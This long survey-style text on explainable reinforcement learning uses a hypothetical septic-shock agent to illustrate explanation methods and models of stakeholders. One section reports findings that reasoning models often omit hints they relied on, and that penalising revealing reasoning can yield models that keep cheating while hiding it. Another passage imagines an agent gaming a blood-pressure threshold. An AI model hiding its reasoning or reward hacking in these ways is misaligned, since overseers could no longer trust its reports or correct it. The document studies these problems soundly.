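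The method only works if the reward can be split into components, and someone has to do this before training starts. The vasopressin agent of Kalimouttou and colleagues would suit it because its reward has five components, but a Go program that gets one point for winning would not. The totals also don't show when the rewards arrive. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits each component again by time, which could show the doctor whether the −3.0 for overload falls in the next four hours or the next two days.

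Anderson and colleagues combined decomposition with saliency by computing a separate set of maps for each bar of the chart. They altered whole properties instead of blurring pixels, for example by turning a friendly fort into an enemy one. A ranking for the overload bar alone would show the doctor which measurements most affect the −3.0, which is much closer to a medical reason than a ranking for the whole decision. Separate maps also give the recipient more to take in. The participants, who were not AI experts, began with a 20-minute tutorial that described saliency maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". That description is easy to remember, but it encourages people to think the map shows where the AI is looking, when it shows what happens if someone changes the input.

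### Causal chains

A bar chart can show that fluid leads to overload but not how. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with an *action influence model*, a diagram whose points are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each arrow is labelled with the action that triggers it. A person draws the diagram, and during training a regression program learns an equation for each arrow from the agent's experience. One equation, for instance, predicts how many supply depots there will be after the agent orders one.

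The method answers "why this action?" by following the arrows from the action to the rewards. In the invented case, the chain might run from the vasopressor to tighter blood vessels, then to higher blood pressure, better blood flow to the organs, and survival. Long chains could overwhelm people, so Madumal and colleagues keep only the first and last links. The doctor would read that the vasopressor tightens the blood vessels and that better blood flow to the organs leads to survival, but not that the drug raises blood pressure, which the doctor is watching on the monitor.

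To answer "why not the other action?", the method works out a second chain for the alternative and reports where the two chains differ. In Madumal and colleagues' example from the strategy game *StarCraft II*, a user asks why the agent did not build barracks. The explanation is that building supply depots is more desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. This explanation is based on a comparison between the one depot that exists and the three at which barracks would have become the better choice.

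This form is the most natural to read, and recipients need to know only what the variables mean. But Madumal and colleagues give everyone the same shortened chain. They define an explanation as the causes that the recipient does not already know, yet they assume they have no information about what the recipient knows. An intensive-care doctor would find the link between vasopressors and blood vessels too obvious to mention, while the patient's daughter may need that link and the two after it.

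Developers have another reason to be wary of it. The agents are *model-free*, so they learn which actions lead to reward without learning how their surroundings work. The chain describes someone's diagram of the world, fitted to data, rather than anything the agent computed. Madumal and colleagues check whether this fitted model can predict the agent's next action, and argue that a model that can't would be useless to a recipient. That is a sensible minimum, but a model could predict the right action and still give the wrong reason for it.

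In *StarCraft II* the diagram had nine variables and four actions, and the rules of the game determine what causes what. Two doctors might draw different diagrams for septic shock. The equations would also come from old records, in which doctors gave vasopressors to the sickest patients. A regression that didn't fully account for how sick those patients were could make the drug appear to cause deaths.

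*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the method to later actions. Most of the 240 explanations that people had written about agents' behaviour mentioned a future action that the current one made possible. The new version therefore adds chains of the form "A enables B and B causes C", and uses a neural network to predict B. For the woman, the explanation might be that giving the vasopressor now makes it possible to start removing fluid tomorrow, which protects her lungs. This answers the doctor's question about what should happen next, which a saliency map or a bar chart does not.

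Another way to compare the agent's policy with a user's alternative is to simulate both. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes how van der Waa and colleagues ran each one for a set number of steps and listed the outcomes that only one of them produced. This method needs a simulator that people trust, but it doesn't need a causal diagram.

### What would have reversed the advice

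A counterfactual explanation shows its recipient a small change to the agent's situation that would have led it to act differently. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$, and defines a counterfactual state $s'$ as one that differs minimally from $s$ but in which the agent takes another action $a'$. In *Space Invaders*, the paper's method produced a frame with one enemy missing. The agent moved left and fired in the real frame but moved right in the altered one, so that enemy evidently mattered to the agent's choice.

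Finding such a frame is difficult because most small changes to an image produce one the game could never display. Olson and colleagues trained one network to compress frames and another to redraw them. The compressed version leaves out information that would reveal the agent's action, so the second network must get it from the agent's action probabilities. The method then shifts the agent's internal representation of the frame until $a'$ becomes likely enough, and redraws the frame to match.

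For the woman, a counterfactual might be that the agent would have recommended fluid if she had received 1.5 litres less since admission. The doctor needs no knowledge of machine learning to consider whether a difference of 1.5 litres should change the recommendation. A developer might discover that the smallest change that reverses the recommendation is changing the time at which a nurse entered a result, which would be a clear sign of a problem.

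The smallest change isn't always useful, though. Nobody can act on "if she were 50 years old", even if 50 may be close to her real age. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* points out that, for agents that act over time, closeness can also mean the number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. Its example is a pair of chess positions that look almost the same, although no sequence of legal moves leads from the first to the second. Similarly, once a patient has been given litres of fluid, removing it takes hours and further treatment with uncertain results.

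The paper therefore separates statements about the past from statements about the future, which psychologists call *prefactuals*. A doctor who is told "If her fluid balance falls by 1.5 litres by morning, the agent will recommend fluid" knows what to watch for overnight. The paper also argues that counterfactuals should be able to change the agent's goals as well as its state. The calculation with the weight $w$ did this by showing that the agent would have recommended fluid if the designers had cared less than 40% as much about overload. A regulator who wants to know whose priorities decided the treatment would find that more informative than any statement about litres.

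Methods for producing counterfactuals are still far from ready for hospital use. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied them to reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. Olson and colleagues say that their method does not try to explain the long-term effects of following a policy, so someone who learns that 1.5 litres would have changed the agent's advice still doesn't know what that advice is supposed to achieve.

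### Choosing which cases to show

Policy summaries are meant for people like the hospital manager, who needs an overview rather than an explanation of one recommendation. Watching the agent at work would take too long, and most of it would be routine, so Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, look for the states in which the choice of action matters most. They measure the importance of a state as the gap between its best and its worst Q-value:

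$$I(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

In the woman's case the difference is $3.0-1.5=1.5$. For a stable patient with Q-values of 4.1 and 4.0 it would be 0.1, and the summary would leave that patient out.

In Amir and Amir's experiments, an agent played 50 simulated games of *Ms. Pac-Man* while the algorithm computed the importance of each state and kept the five most important. It showed each one in a clip of 40 consecutive states, ten of them from after the important moment, because a single frame would mean little. The five clips can easily all show the same kind of situation, so a second version of the algorithm compares each candidate state with the most similar clip in the collection and replaces that clip if the new state is more important.

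Viewers of the clips need to know the game or the medicine well enough to tell good decisions from bad, but they don't need to know anything about Q-values. The clips show what the agent does, and viewers have to infer why. That suits a manager choosing between two agents, but it doesn't help a doctor who needs to know the agent's reasons at three in the morning.

The method also depends on the agent's own judgement of what is important, as Amir and Amir acknowledge. Suppose the stable patient with the values of 4.1 and 4.0 is in fact in great danger, but the agent has failed to learn this. The gap is still 0.1, so the summary leaves out the case that the manager most needed to see. With many actions, however, the score makes almost every patient look important. An agent with 25 dose combinations, like the one in *medR*, could give a nearly healthy patient the maximum of both drugs. It never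 would, but that terrible option still lowers the worst Q-value and so widens the gap.

Amir and Amir also warn that clips don't show how common a situation is. A manager who sees five emergencies may overestimate how often the agent faces one. A hospital also cannot let an untested agent treat 50 patients to collect clips, so it would have to use simulated patients. The manager would then learn only how the agent treats simulated patients.

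### Policies written as rules or trees

The forms described so far add something to the neural network without changing it. The alternative is a policy that people can read. Saulières counted 54 works that produce such a policy directly, for example as a set of rules, a decision tree or an equation, and 34 that train a readable copy of an opaque policy. Half of the copies were decision trees.

A decision tree is a series of questions about the state that leads to an action. A hypothetical branch for the sepsis agent could recommend the vasopressor if the mean blood pressure is below 65 and the patient has received more than three litres of fluid.

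Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a widely used method for copying a network into a decision tree. VIPER first records what the network does in each state as it plays the game, and builds a tree from these records. The tree then plays, and its mistakes lead it into states the network would have avoided. VIPER records what the network would have done in those states, adds these examples to the collection and builds a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

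Not all examples count equally. VIPER draws each state with a probability proportional to

$$\tilde\ell(s)=V^{\pi}(s)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the network's policy. If the network always picks the action with the highest Q-value, $V^\pi(s)$ equals that Q-value, and the formula is the same as Amir and Amir's measure of importance. The tree therefore spends its branches on patients like the woman, for whom the wrong treatment would be costly, and may be careless about those for whom it hardly matters.

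The trees matched the network's perfect score on three simple tasks, including a version of *Pong* in which the agent received the positions of the objects instead of an image. They had fewer than 1,000 nodes, which Bastani and colleagues call relatively small. That is small for a computer, which they wanted to use to prove properties of the policy. For a toy version of *Pong*, their checker found a situation in which the tree would lose. After slightly lengthening the paddle, they could prove that the tree never loses. A regulator would value that guarantee more than any explanation, but nobody has to read the tree to get it.

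*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) separates the effort of working out one decision from the effort of reading the whole policy. A balanced decision tree with 1,000 nodes has about 500 end points, but it reaches any one of them in about nine questions. A doctor could follow nine questions for one patient, while a hospital committee that wanted to approve the whole policy would have to read about 500 rules.

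Kohler and colleagues estimated the two kinds of effort without human readers, by measuring how long a computer takes to compute an action and how many bytes the policy takes up when written as a plain program. No kind of policy they tested gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task, and making a policy more readable did not always make it perform worse. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with trees that are already explicit and prune them. After each cut, they run the policy again and keep the change only if the policy passes a test that it is not meaningfully worse than before.

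If the hospital uses the tree itself to advise doctors, the explanation is exact, because the tree is the policy. If it keeps the network and shows doctors the tree, which only approximates the network, they may get wrong explanations, as one of Wu and colleagues' practitioners did. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree also performs poorly if it approximates its network badly.

Readable rules also need explaining. The doctor can compare "more than three litres" with the guidelines and predict what the agent will recommend for the next patient, which is more than a saliency map offers. But the tree doesn't show why the threshold is three litres rather than four, because that number came from the reward function and the training data, and neither appears in the tree. The rule gives the patient's daughter an answer only if someone can also tell her the reason for the threshold.

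### Reasoning text from language models

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, many of which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Users may read this text, or a summary of it, as an explanation, and developers and automatic monitors search it for signs of misbehaviour. It requires less prior knowledge than any of the other forms, since a doctor or a patient could read a paragraph about fluid overload. But training often rewards a correct final answer whether or not the text reflects how the model reached it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the percentages may no longer hold. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues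 (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that strong penalties for reasoning text that revealed cheating could produce a model that kept cheating but no longer mentioned it. A developer who trains a model to write more acceptable reasoning could therefore make the text less useful as evidence of what the model is doing.

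## Who the stakeholders are: models by role and by knowledge

XRL researchers have classified their methods far more carefully than they have classified the people who will use them. Saulières sorts methods by what they explain and how they explain it, so a hospital that needs to explain an agent to a regulator can't use his categories to look up methods suited to regulators. *Explainable reinforcement and causal learning for improving trust to 6G stakeholders* is a partial exception. It matches methods to the needs of each stakeholder group, and describes most research on explainable AI as "stakeholder-agnostic".

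General models of stakeholders come from research on explainable machine learning as a whole. Most sort people by role, such as those who run a system and those who are affected by its decisions. A rival model sorts people separately by what they know and what they need. The choice of model affects whom a developer consults and what the developer assumes about them beforehand.

### Four communities

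In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), Preece, Harborne and colleagues divide people by their motive for wanting an explanation. Developers build applications and want help with testing and debugging. Theorists want to understand neural networks for their own sake, and some of their work is called "artificial neuroscience". Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as computer scientists, want assurance that a system is fair and that someone is accountable for it. Users need help deciding whether to act on an output or justifying what they did. If an insurance company prices its policies with an AI tool, Preece and colleagues count the employee who operates it, the company's director and the client as users.

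Preece and colleagues connect these motives with a distinction from software engineering. *Verification* checks whether engineers have built the system right, and *validation* checks whether they have built the right system. Preece and colleagues suggest, while admitting they may be overgeneralising, that developers and theorists care more about verification and therefore want to see a system's inner workings. In their view, users and ethicists care more about validation, for which an account of the system's behaviour is often enough.

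The division is less clear in reinforcement learning because engineers also write the agent's objective. A developer might discover that the sepsis agent earns reward by holding patients just above a blood-pressure threshold without making them any better. The learning algorithm has worked correctly, so verification finds no errors. The fault is in the reward function, which makes it a validation problem, and the developer needs to know about it as urgently as any user does.

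Preece and colleagues also remark that developers, theorists and ethicists write most of the literature on explainable AI, while users generally don't contribute to it. Nobody counted authors to confirm this, but if true, it would help explain why few papers test explanations on users.

It is unclear where the patient belongs in this scheme. Preece and colleagues count people affected by a system's decisions as users, but concede in a footnote that these people might belong with the ethicists, depending on how much power they feel they have over the effects. In any case, a user group that includes the doctor on duty, the hospital's director and an unconscious patient is too mixed to design an explanation for.

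### Six roles

The same five researchers proposed a finer division that year in *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018). They describe a machine learning "ecosystem" of one system and everyone who interacts with it or is affected by it. They distinguish six roles, and one person can hold several.

| Role | What the person does | What the person wants | In the sepsis case |
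|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Owns or builds the system | To improve it | The developer, the company, and doctors who advised them |
| Operator | Gives the system inputs and receives its outputs | To put the right question and pass on useful information | The doctor on duty |
| Executor | Makes the decision | To decide well | The doctor, the patient or her daughter |
| Decision-subject | Lives with the decision | To know the reason for it and perhaps challenge it | The woman |
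| Data-subject | Appears in the training data | To protect their privacy and know how their data affects others | Earlier patients |
| Examiner | Tests, audits or investigates the system | To check compliance and reconstruct past decisions | The regulator |

Tomsett and colleagues then ask what would help each role. They separate explanations of a system's outputs from *transparency*, meaning information about its internal workings and training data. Creators and examiners need both, while executors mostly need explanations. Data-subjects never see an output unless they also operate the system, so only transparency can help them. A former patient might want to know whether withdrawing her record would change anything. Withdrawal would have no effect on a neural network policy until someone retrained the network, but it would immediately affect a system that compares each new patient directly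 with stored records.

Examiners have a particular difficulty with reinforcement learning. An examiner who wants to know why the agent recommended a vasopressor in March needs it to respond as it did then. Tomsett and colleagues warn that reproducing its earlier behavior could be very costly if the agent keeps learning from its surroundings, since today's version may recommend something else and give another reason. The hospital would have to store every version. An agent that learned once from old records and then stayed fixed would be much easier to investigate.

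These roles depend on who makes the decisions, not on job titles. In a bank, the same employee enters a loan application and announces the result. But if senior staff have already decided how to turn a risk score into an offer, Tomsett and colleagues call the senior staff the executors. Similarly, if a hospital required its doctors to follow the agent, its managers would be the executors and the doctor on duty would be only an operator, with the same medical knowledge as before but no decision to apply it to.

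The researchers developed the six roles by discussing scenarios and earlier papers. They call the model a first draft and did not ask any operators or decision-subjects what they wanted.

### Interviews with eighteen professionals

In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals with experience of AI or autonomous systems, including developers, lawyers, evaluators and people who had used such systems in military work. The interviews averaged 23 minutes and followed seven open questions, such as how someone had explained an AI system to the participant and whether more knowledge would have helped.

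The researchers expected all the interviewees to want explanations, and better ones than they usually got. Only about half of the interviewees said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Four said that they didn't care or didn't need to know how the AI works, and three said explicitly that they did want to know. This challenges the assumption that end users and other stakeholders all need explanations. That assumption is behind DARPA's programme on explainable AI, which also paid for the interviews.

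The participants still cared about understanding the systems. Eleven described situations where they or others must be able to examine technical details. Many preferred to "poke around" by changing the inputs and watching what happened, or to question an engineer. One had learned more from strangers on YouTube than from any official source. Most wanted to know about the data behind a system more than about its algorithm. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that people would rather work out an explanation for themselves, with good material and access to the right people, than receive a finished one.

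The figure of one half comes from what people happened to say in short conversations, and someone who never mentions wanting an explanation may still want one. All the participants had postgraduate degrees, and the researchers found them through professional contacts. None took part as someone affected by an AI system's decision. The interviews can't show what share of doctors or patients want explanations, but they show that an always-open explanation window will annoy or bore some of its intended users.

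Hoffman and colleagues used the interviews to compile a "Playbook" for developers, with entries for nine kinds of role. Each entry lists what people in that role want explained. Most also list the people or information they need access to, and some include cautions. Trainers, for example, want a rich set of edge cases, the unusual situations in which a system is likely to fail. Evaluators want to be able to contact the developers when a system does something bizarre. For the sepsis agent, this might mean giving the doctor the developers' telephone number as well as a bar chart.

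The entries overlap a good deal. Lawyers and procurement staff both wanted to know about a system's biases and limits, and end users and policy analysts may both need edge cases. Hoffman and colleagues call these overlaps "role clusters" and conclude that different stakeholders sometimes need the same explanation. They also came to doubt that people belong to fixed groups, because all but two participants had experience in more than one role.

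The Playbook has no entry for patients or others whose only role is to be affected by a system's decisions. Participants also talked about other people's needs more often than their own, so part of the Playbook describes needs second-hand.

### Separating what people know from what they need

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection to roles, arguing that they conflate what a person knows with what a person needs. The label "creator" suggests someone who understands machine learning and needs debugging tools. But an auditor who understands machine learning far less well may want the same detailed view of a system, and a patient with no technical training may be the first to notice an error. Needs can also change while the role stays the same, because a doctor who has worked with an agent for a year will no longer ask what a beginner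 asks.

The objection is partly fair to Tomsett and colleagues. They write that people's beliefs and goals depend on their roles, but they offer this as a guide to further analysis rather than as a rule.

Suresh and colleagues are equally critical of scales that run from "novice" to "expert", which mainly measure theoretical knowledge and overlook what people know from practice. For example, doctors who have never studied machine learning have worked with other imperfect clinical technology and can suggest cases for testing a new tool.

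They propose a grid instead of a scale. *Formal* knowledge is found in textbooks. *Instrumental* knowledge is the ability to apply formal knowledge, which people acquire by using tools. *Personal* knowledge includes the memories, habits and values that come from a person's own life. Each kind can concern machine learning, the *data domain* (the subject of the data, here medicine) or the *milieu* (the physical and social surroundings in which people meet the system).

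Suresh and colleagues then looked for these kinds of knowledge in 58 papers on interpretability. For each combination in the grid, the table gives examples from intensive care and the number of papers that mentioned that combination.

| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of Q-learning (15) | Training an agent with standard software (23) | A developer's feel for settings that usually work (2) |
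| Data domain | Theories of sepsis and its treatment (19) | Reading a monitor and adjusting a drip (17) | Memories of one's own illness (12) |
| Milieu | Research on unequal access to care (4) | Everyday experience with apps that make recommendations (10) | A family's values and its past dealings with hospitals (13) |

The other half of the framework describes needs, on three levels. At the top are two long-term *goals*, understanding the model and trusting it. Below them are seven *objectives*, again with the number of papers that mentioned each:

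- debugging or improving the model (21)
- complying with standards or regulations (17)
- working out how to act on its output (13)
- justifying actions that the output influenced (21)
- finding out how one's own data is used (6)
- learning about the subject (10)
- contesting a decision (7)

The bottom level consists of five *tasks*, such as judging whether a particular prediction is reliable or finding out which factors influence it. A task can serve several objectives. If the sepsis agent treats older patients differently for no medical reason, the doctor needs to spot this to decide whether to follow the advice, and the daughter needs to spot it to complain.

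At least two of the researchers coded each paper, and they resolved disagreements through discussion. Every category appeared in more than one paper, which Suresh and colleagues take as a sign that the framework describes the field well. This is only moderate support, because they had drawn many of the categories from the same literature. They also excluded papers that introduced a technique without discussing its users, so the counts describe the part of the field that pays more attention to users.

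Three times as many papers discuss justifying a decision as contesting one. The papers that discuss contesting decisions or controlling one's data mostly argue on legal grounds that people should be able to do so, and few offer a method. Researchers who set out to serve stakeholders have evidently thought more about the people who make decisions than about the people affected by them.

### The doctor and the patient

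Tomsett and colleagues consider a medical advice system much like the sepsis agent. They list both the patient and medical professionals as its executors, but call this debatable. The doctor makes decisions on the system's advice and would have to answer for them to a medical regulator. But the patient ultimately decides on her own treatment, and if she can't, her representative may be the executor. For the woman with septic shock, the executor could therefore be her doctor or her daughter, and a sound explanation for one might be useless to the other.

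Suresh and colleagues argue from this pair that roles are a poor guide to what people need, since doctor and patient can both be executors yet differ greatly in medical knowledge. Their grid separates the two by what they know. The doctor has formal and instrumental knowledge of sepsis. The woman has personal knowledge that no doctor has, such as how she would feel about living with damaged kidneys. An explanation for the doctor can mention lactate without defining it. One for the woman should describe how each treatment might affect her life afterwards, so that she can apply what she knows.

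The disagreement is clearer if the daughter is an intensive-care nurse. Tomsett and colleagues would still class her as her mother's representative, but she would be much closer to the doctor on the grid, because she can follow a chart of expected rewards that would baffle most relatives.

Suppose a second intensive-care doctor reviews the case a month later on behalf of the regulator. This doctor knows as much as the one who was on duty, so the grid doesn't distinguish them. Suresh and colleagues could still distinguish them by objective, since one had to act on the advice and the other has to check compliance. But their framework deliberately doesn't derive objectives from roles, so someone has to find out what each doctor wants. Tomsett and colleagues' label "examiner" gives a developer a sensible first guess at what the reviewer wants. It also records the reviewer's authority over the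 case, which knowledge alone doesn't confer.

A study of a real product gives the grid some support. For *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?*, Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo (2021) followed a Nordic start-up for six months while it developed LungX, which scores lung X-rays of COVID-19 patients to help hospitals plan care. The product owner thought radiologists would want a quick score, because they can find common abnormalities easily, while a junior doctor in the emergency department would want help finding them. Both kinds of doctor would operate the tool, so their roles don't explain the difference.

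The company also learned that radiologists at one hospital were already scoring X-rays by hand because intensive-care doctors wanted a number to track a patient's progress, so it automated that kind of score. After talking with clinicians, it also replaced heat maps on the X-rays with simple boxes. Suresh and colleagues would say that the company built on the doctors' instrumental knowledge, meaning the tools and habits they already had.

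However, Gerlings and colleagues interviewed only seven people, all employees of the company. Some were medically trained, but no hospital was using LungX yet, so there were no radiologists, intensive-care doctors or patients to interview as users. The study includes patients as one of its four stakeholder groups, but the employees imagined what their concerns would be.

### Cases from reinforcement learning that fit badly

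Both models describe a system that produces an output which a person then uses. Many reinforcement learning agents don't work that way.

Suppose the hospital connects the sepsis agent to an infusion pump, which adjusts the vasopressor dose every minute without human approval. Tomsett and colleagues state that an ecosystem always contains executors. They allow machines to fill roles, and in one of their examples a website is both operator and executor, so the pump or the agent could count as the executor here. But an explanation is of no use to a pump. People still make two decisions: someone chose to let the agent run unattended, and a nurse has to judge when to switch it off. They need to know how the policy behaves across many patients and where it fails. An explanation of a single dose would help them very little.

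Suresh and colleagues' framework fits the nurse's case slightly better, since none of its objectives requires an executor and one of its tasks is to understand a model's strengths and limitations. But it is still worded as if a model makes predictions and people take the actions, whereas the nurse has to decide when to interrupt a series of actions already under way.

A teammate is harder to classify. A firefighter who searches a building alongside a robot trained by reinforcement learning, for example, has three roles at once. The firefighter is an operator because their movements influence the robot, an executor because they watch it to decide where to go, and a decision-subject because its mistakes may hurt them. None of these labels captures the firefighter's most pressing need, which is to know what the robot will do next.

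Suresh and colleagues found this need in one of their 58 papers, which was about understanding an agent well enough to share control of a task with it. They coded it under the long-term goal of understanding the model. But they say that nobody achieves their goals directly and that these develop through repeated exposure, whereas the firefighter has a few seconds. In this case, predicting what the agent will do next ought to be a separate objective.

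Bystanders never chose to deal with the agent and may not know that it exists. A visitor who meets a delivery robot in a hospital corridor is a decision-subject if the term covers everyone an agent's choices affect, but then the visitor has the same role as a patient whose treatment depends on an agent. On Suresh and colleagues' grid, the visitor may have only personal knowledge of the milieu, such as how people normally pass each other in a corridor. Knowing this helps a designer, because the visitor will expect the robot to behave the same way.

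The engineering standard IEEE P7001 deals with bystanders more directly. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) reports that the standard treats the wider public and bystanders as a separate group, alongside end users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Its requirements include warning bystanders that sensors are collecting information. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the adopted version sets out five levels of transparency for each stakeholder group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. A light showing which way the robot is about to turn would probably help the visitor in the corridor more than an account of the robot's rewards.

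Other stakeholders helped teach the agent what to aim for. A panel of doctors may have chosen the weights in the sepsis agent's reward function. Companies also pay people to rate language models' answers and use the ratings in training. Tomsett and colleagues count subject experts who help train a system as creators, which puts the panel and the raters in the same role as the engineers. But an engineer can inspect the trained policy, and a rater usually can't. A rater might reasonably ask whether the agent learned what the raters intended. A doctor on the panel might ask whether a heavy penalty for fluid overload has led the agent to withhold fluid from patients who needed it.

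The grid suits these people well because it can describe a doctor on the panel who knows a great deal about medicine and perhaps nothing about Q-learning, yet wants to improve the agent. Suresh and colleagues state that debugging is not only for engineers. But neither stakeholder model has a specific place for choosing the agent's objective. A regulator who asks whose priorities decided the treatment would have to look for the answer among the creators.

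One person may also hold two roles. The doctor on duty, for example, could have sat on the panel that chose the weights. Tomsett and colleagues allow any combination of roles, and *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) gives the example of a developer who acts as a validator during an audit. According to *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026), Langer and colleagues also stress that people can belong to several groups and that members of one group differ in expertise. Someone with two roles may need a different explanation in each. On a night shift, the doctor needs a short reason for one recommendation, but at the panel's next meeting the same doctor needs to see how the weights have affected hundreds of patients.

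In Suresh and colleagues' account, the doctor has the same knowledge on both occasions and only the objective changes, so both explanations can use the same medical vocabulary and refer to the same reward types. But if the regulator asked this doctor to examine the agent, the doctor would be judging a reward function they had helped write. A developer who recorded only knowledge and objectives would see that the doctor was well qualified but miss this conflict of interest, which the doctor's roles reveal.

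### When stakeholders want different things

Conflicts also arise between people, and Tomsett and colleagues discuss several. A lender may worry that loan applicants will game a system they understand too well. Counterfactual explanations make gaming easy because they tell the recipient exactly what to change. In the sepsis case, suppose a doctor prefers to give fluid and learns that the agent would recommend it if the woman had received 1.5 litres less. The doctor could leave some of the earlier fluid off the chart. The agent would then recommend fluid, and the woman would be in more danger.

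Some changes of this kind are legitimate. An applicant who pays off a debt because of an explanation becomes a safer borrower, which the lender should welcome. Cheating becomes possible when people can change the record without changing the facts. Hiding the threshold from the doctor would therefore be a poor solution, and it would be better to take the fluid total directly from the pumps.

The owner's interest in protecting trade secrets conflicts with almost everyone else's interest in understanding the system. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that owners ultimately decide how much each role may see, and suggest that an owner could limit what people other than creators learn about the system's workings. In reinforcement learning, such limits could hide the most important choices. The weights in a reward function may be part of what a company sells, but they also determine how much harm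 from fluid overload the agent will accept for a better chance of survival. Showing the weights only to examiners would protect the company, but patients would then have to rely on an examiner to object on their behalf.

Privacy creates a conflict between users and the people in the training data. According to Preece and colleagues, subject experts like explanations made up of similar past cases, so this form especially suits users and ethicists. Tomsett and colleagues identify the same form as one to withhold from some roles, because it can reveal personal data. A doctor would learn a lot from seeing the three earlier patients who most resembled the woman, but if one of them had a rare disease, a member of staff might recognise that patient even without a name. Summaries of larger groups would be safer but would lose the details that make a case convincing.

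Regulators may want formal, complete documentation, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that this can conflict with end users' desire for simplicity and managers' desire to build trust. Giving each group its own document eases the problem, as long as the documents agree. A reassuring leaflet for families would be deceptive if it left out a risk that appeared in the regulator's file.

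Some explanations mainly benefit the organisation that provides them. In a few of the papers that Suresh and colleagues coded, the purpose of an explanation was to persuade its recipient. They left persuasion out of their framework because companies impose that need on stakeholders, who don't have it themselves. This keeps the framework focused on the recipient but omits one of the main reasons an organisation might pay for explanations. A hospital that fears complaints could prefer an explanation that calms the daughter to one that would help her find a mistake.

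The form of an explanation can favour the organisation even if nobody intends it. Suresh and colleagues describe a mortgage applicant from a neighbourhood that has suffered *redlining*, the practice of denying loans to whole districts, often on racial grounds. An explanation that she would have got the loan with $3,000 more income may be accurate, but it suggests that she is the one who must change, and it doesn't show whether the system treats her neighbourhood unfairly. The statement about 1.5 litres of fluid has the same weakness, because it attributes the advice to the patient's history when the designers' penalty for fluid overload was just as necessary to the result.

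Suresh and colleagues borrow the idea of *interest convergence* from critical race theory, which holds that people in power tend to support goals that also serve their own interests. They infer that explanations will fit the needs of executives and engineers unless people with opposing interests help to design them. They counted far more papers that discuss justifying decisions than contesting them, which is consistent with this inference, but researchers could also neglect contestation because it is harder to study.

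Siding with the affected person is not always right, however. In one of Tomsett and colleagues' scenarios, a military system helps to identify a target. The target would like to know how to avoid detection, but no army will explain that to him. A list of stakeholders and their wishes can reveal such a conflict, but somebody still has to judge whose wishes are legitimate.

### Which model to use

Preece and colleagues' four communities are most useful for reading the literature. A reader who knows that an author is a theorist will not expect the paper's explanations to help a nurse. The communities are too broad for designing an explanation.

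Tomsett and colleagues' roles work best as a checklist at the start of a project. A team that goes through them is unlikely to forget the earlier patients in its training data or the official who may later investigate a death. The roles also show who answers to whom, which helps in deciding what each person may see. For an agent that acts by itself, the team should add the people who authorise and interrupt it, its human teammates, passers-by and whoever chose the reward.

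Hoffman and colleagues' Playbook suits organisations that buy or introduce a system, because it covers training, testing and access to engineers as well as explanations. It is also the only one of the four based on interviews, although these were with professionals, not patients.

Suresh and colleagues' framework is the most helpful for planning a user study. Under this framework, medical students could substitute for intensive-care doctors who are too busy to take part, because they share some of the doctors' formal knowledge, but not when the result depends on years of practice at the bedside. Knowledge is harder to observe than a role, and Suresh and colleagues found personal knowledge the most difficult kind to define, so a team would have to talk to people before filling in the grid.

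A team can use roles to find the people and the grid to question them. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* recommends a similar combination, in which designers start from a classification of users and then consider each person's domain knowledge, technical knowledge and goals. None of these proposals comes with an experiment showing that recipients did better with explanations from a team that used a model of stakeholders than with explanations from a team that didn't.

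## When an explanation has succeeded

A hospital choosing between a bar chart and a causal chain to explain an agent's advice must first decide what the explanation should achieve. Doctors might prefer the chart, predict the agent's advice better with the chain, and treat their patients the same way with either. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) judge an explanation by whether it helps to satisfy stakeholders' *desiderata*, the things people want from a system, such as safety, fairness or ease of debugging. By this standard, an explanation fails if it doesn't help to satisfy any of these desiderata, even if everyone understands it.

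### From method to desideratum

The model is a chain with three links:

$$\text{approach}\;\rightarrow\;\text{information}\;\rightarrow\;\text{understanding}\;\rightarrow\;\text{satisfied desiderata}$$

An *explainability approach* is a method for extracting information from a system and presenting it to someone. The information helps that person understand the system, which affects how far the system satisfies their desiderata. For the sepsis agent, the approach could be reward decomposition, and the information would be the chart on which fluid overload outweighs survival and organ damage. A doctor who reads the chart understands that the agent recommends the vasopressor to avoid overload. This helps a doctor who wants to know when to overrule the agent, because they can check whether overload is a real danger for this patient.

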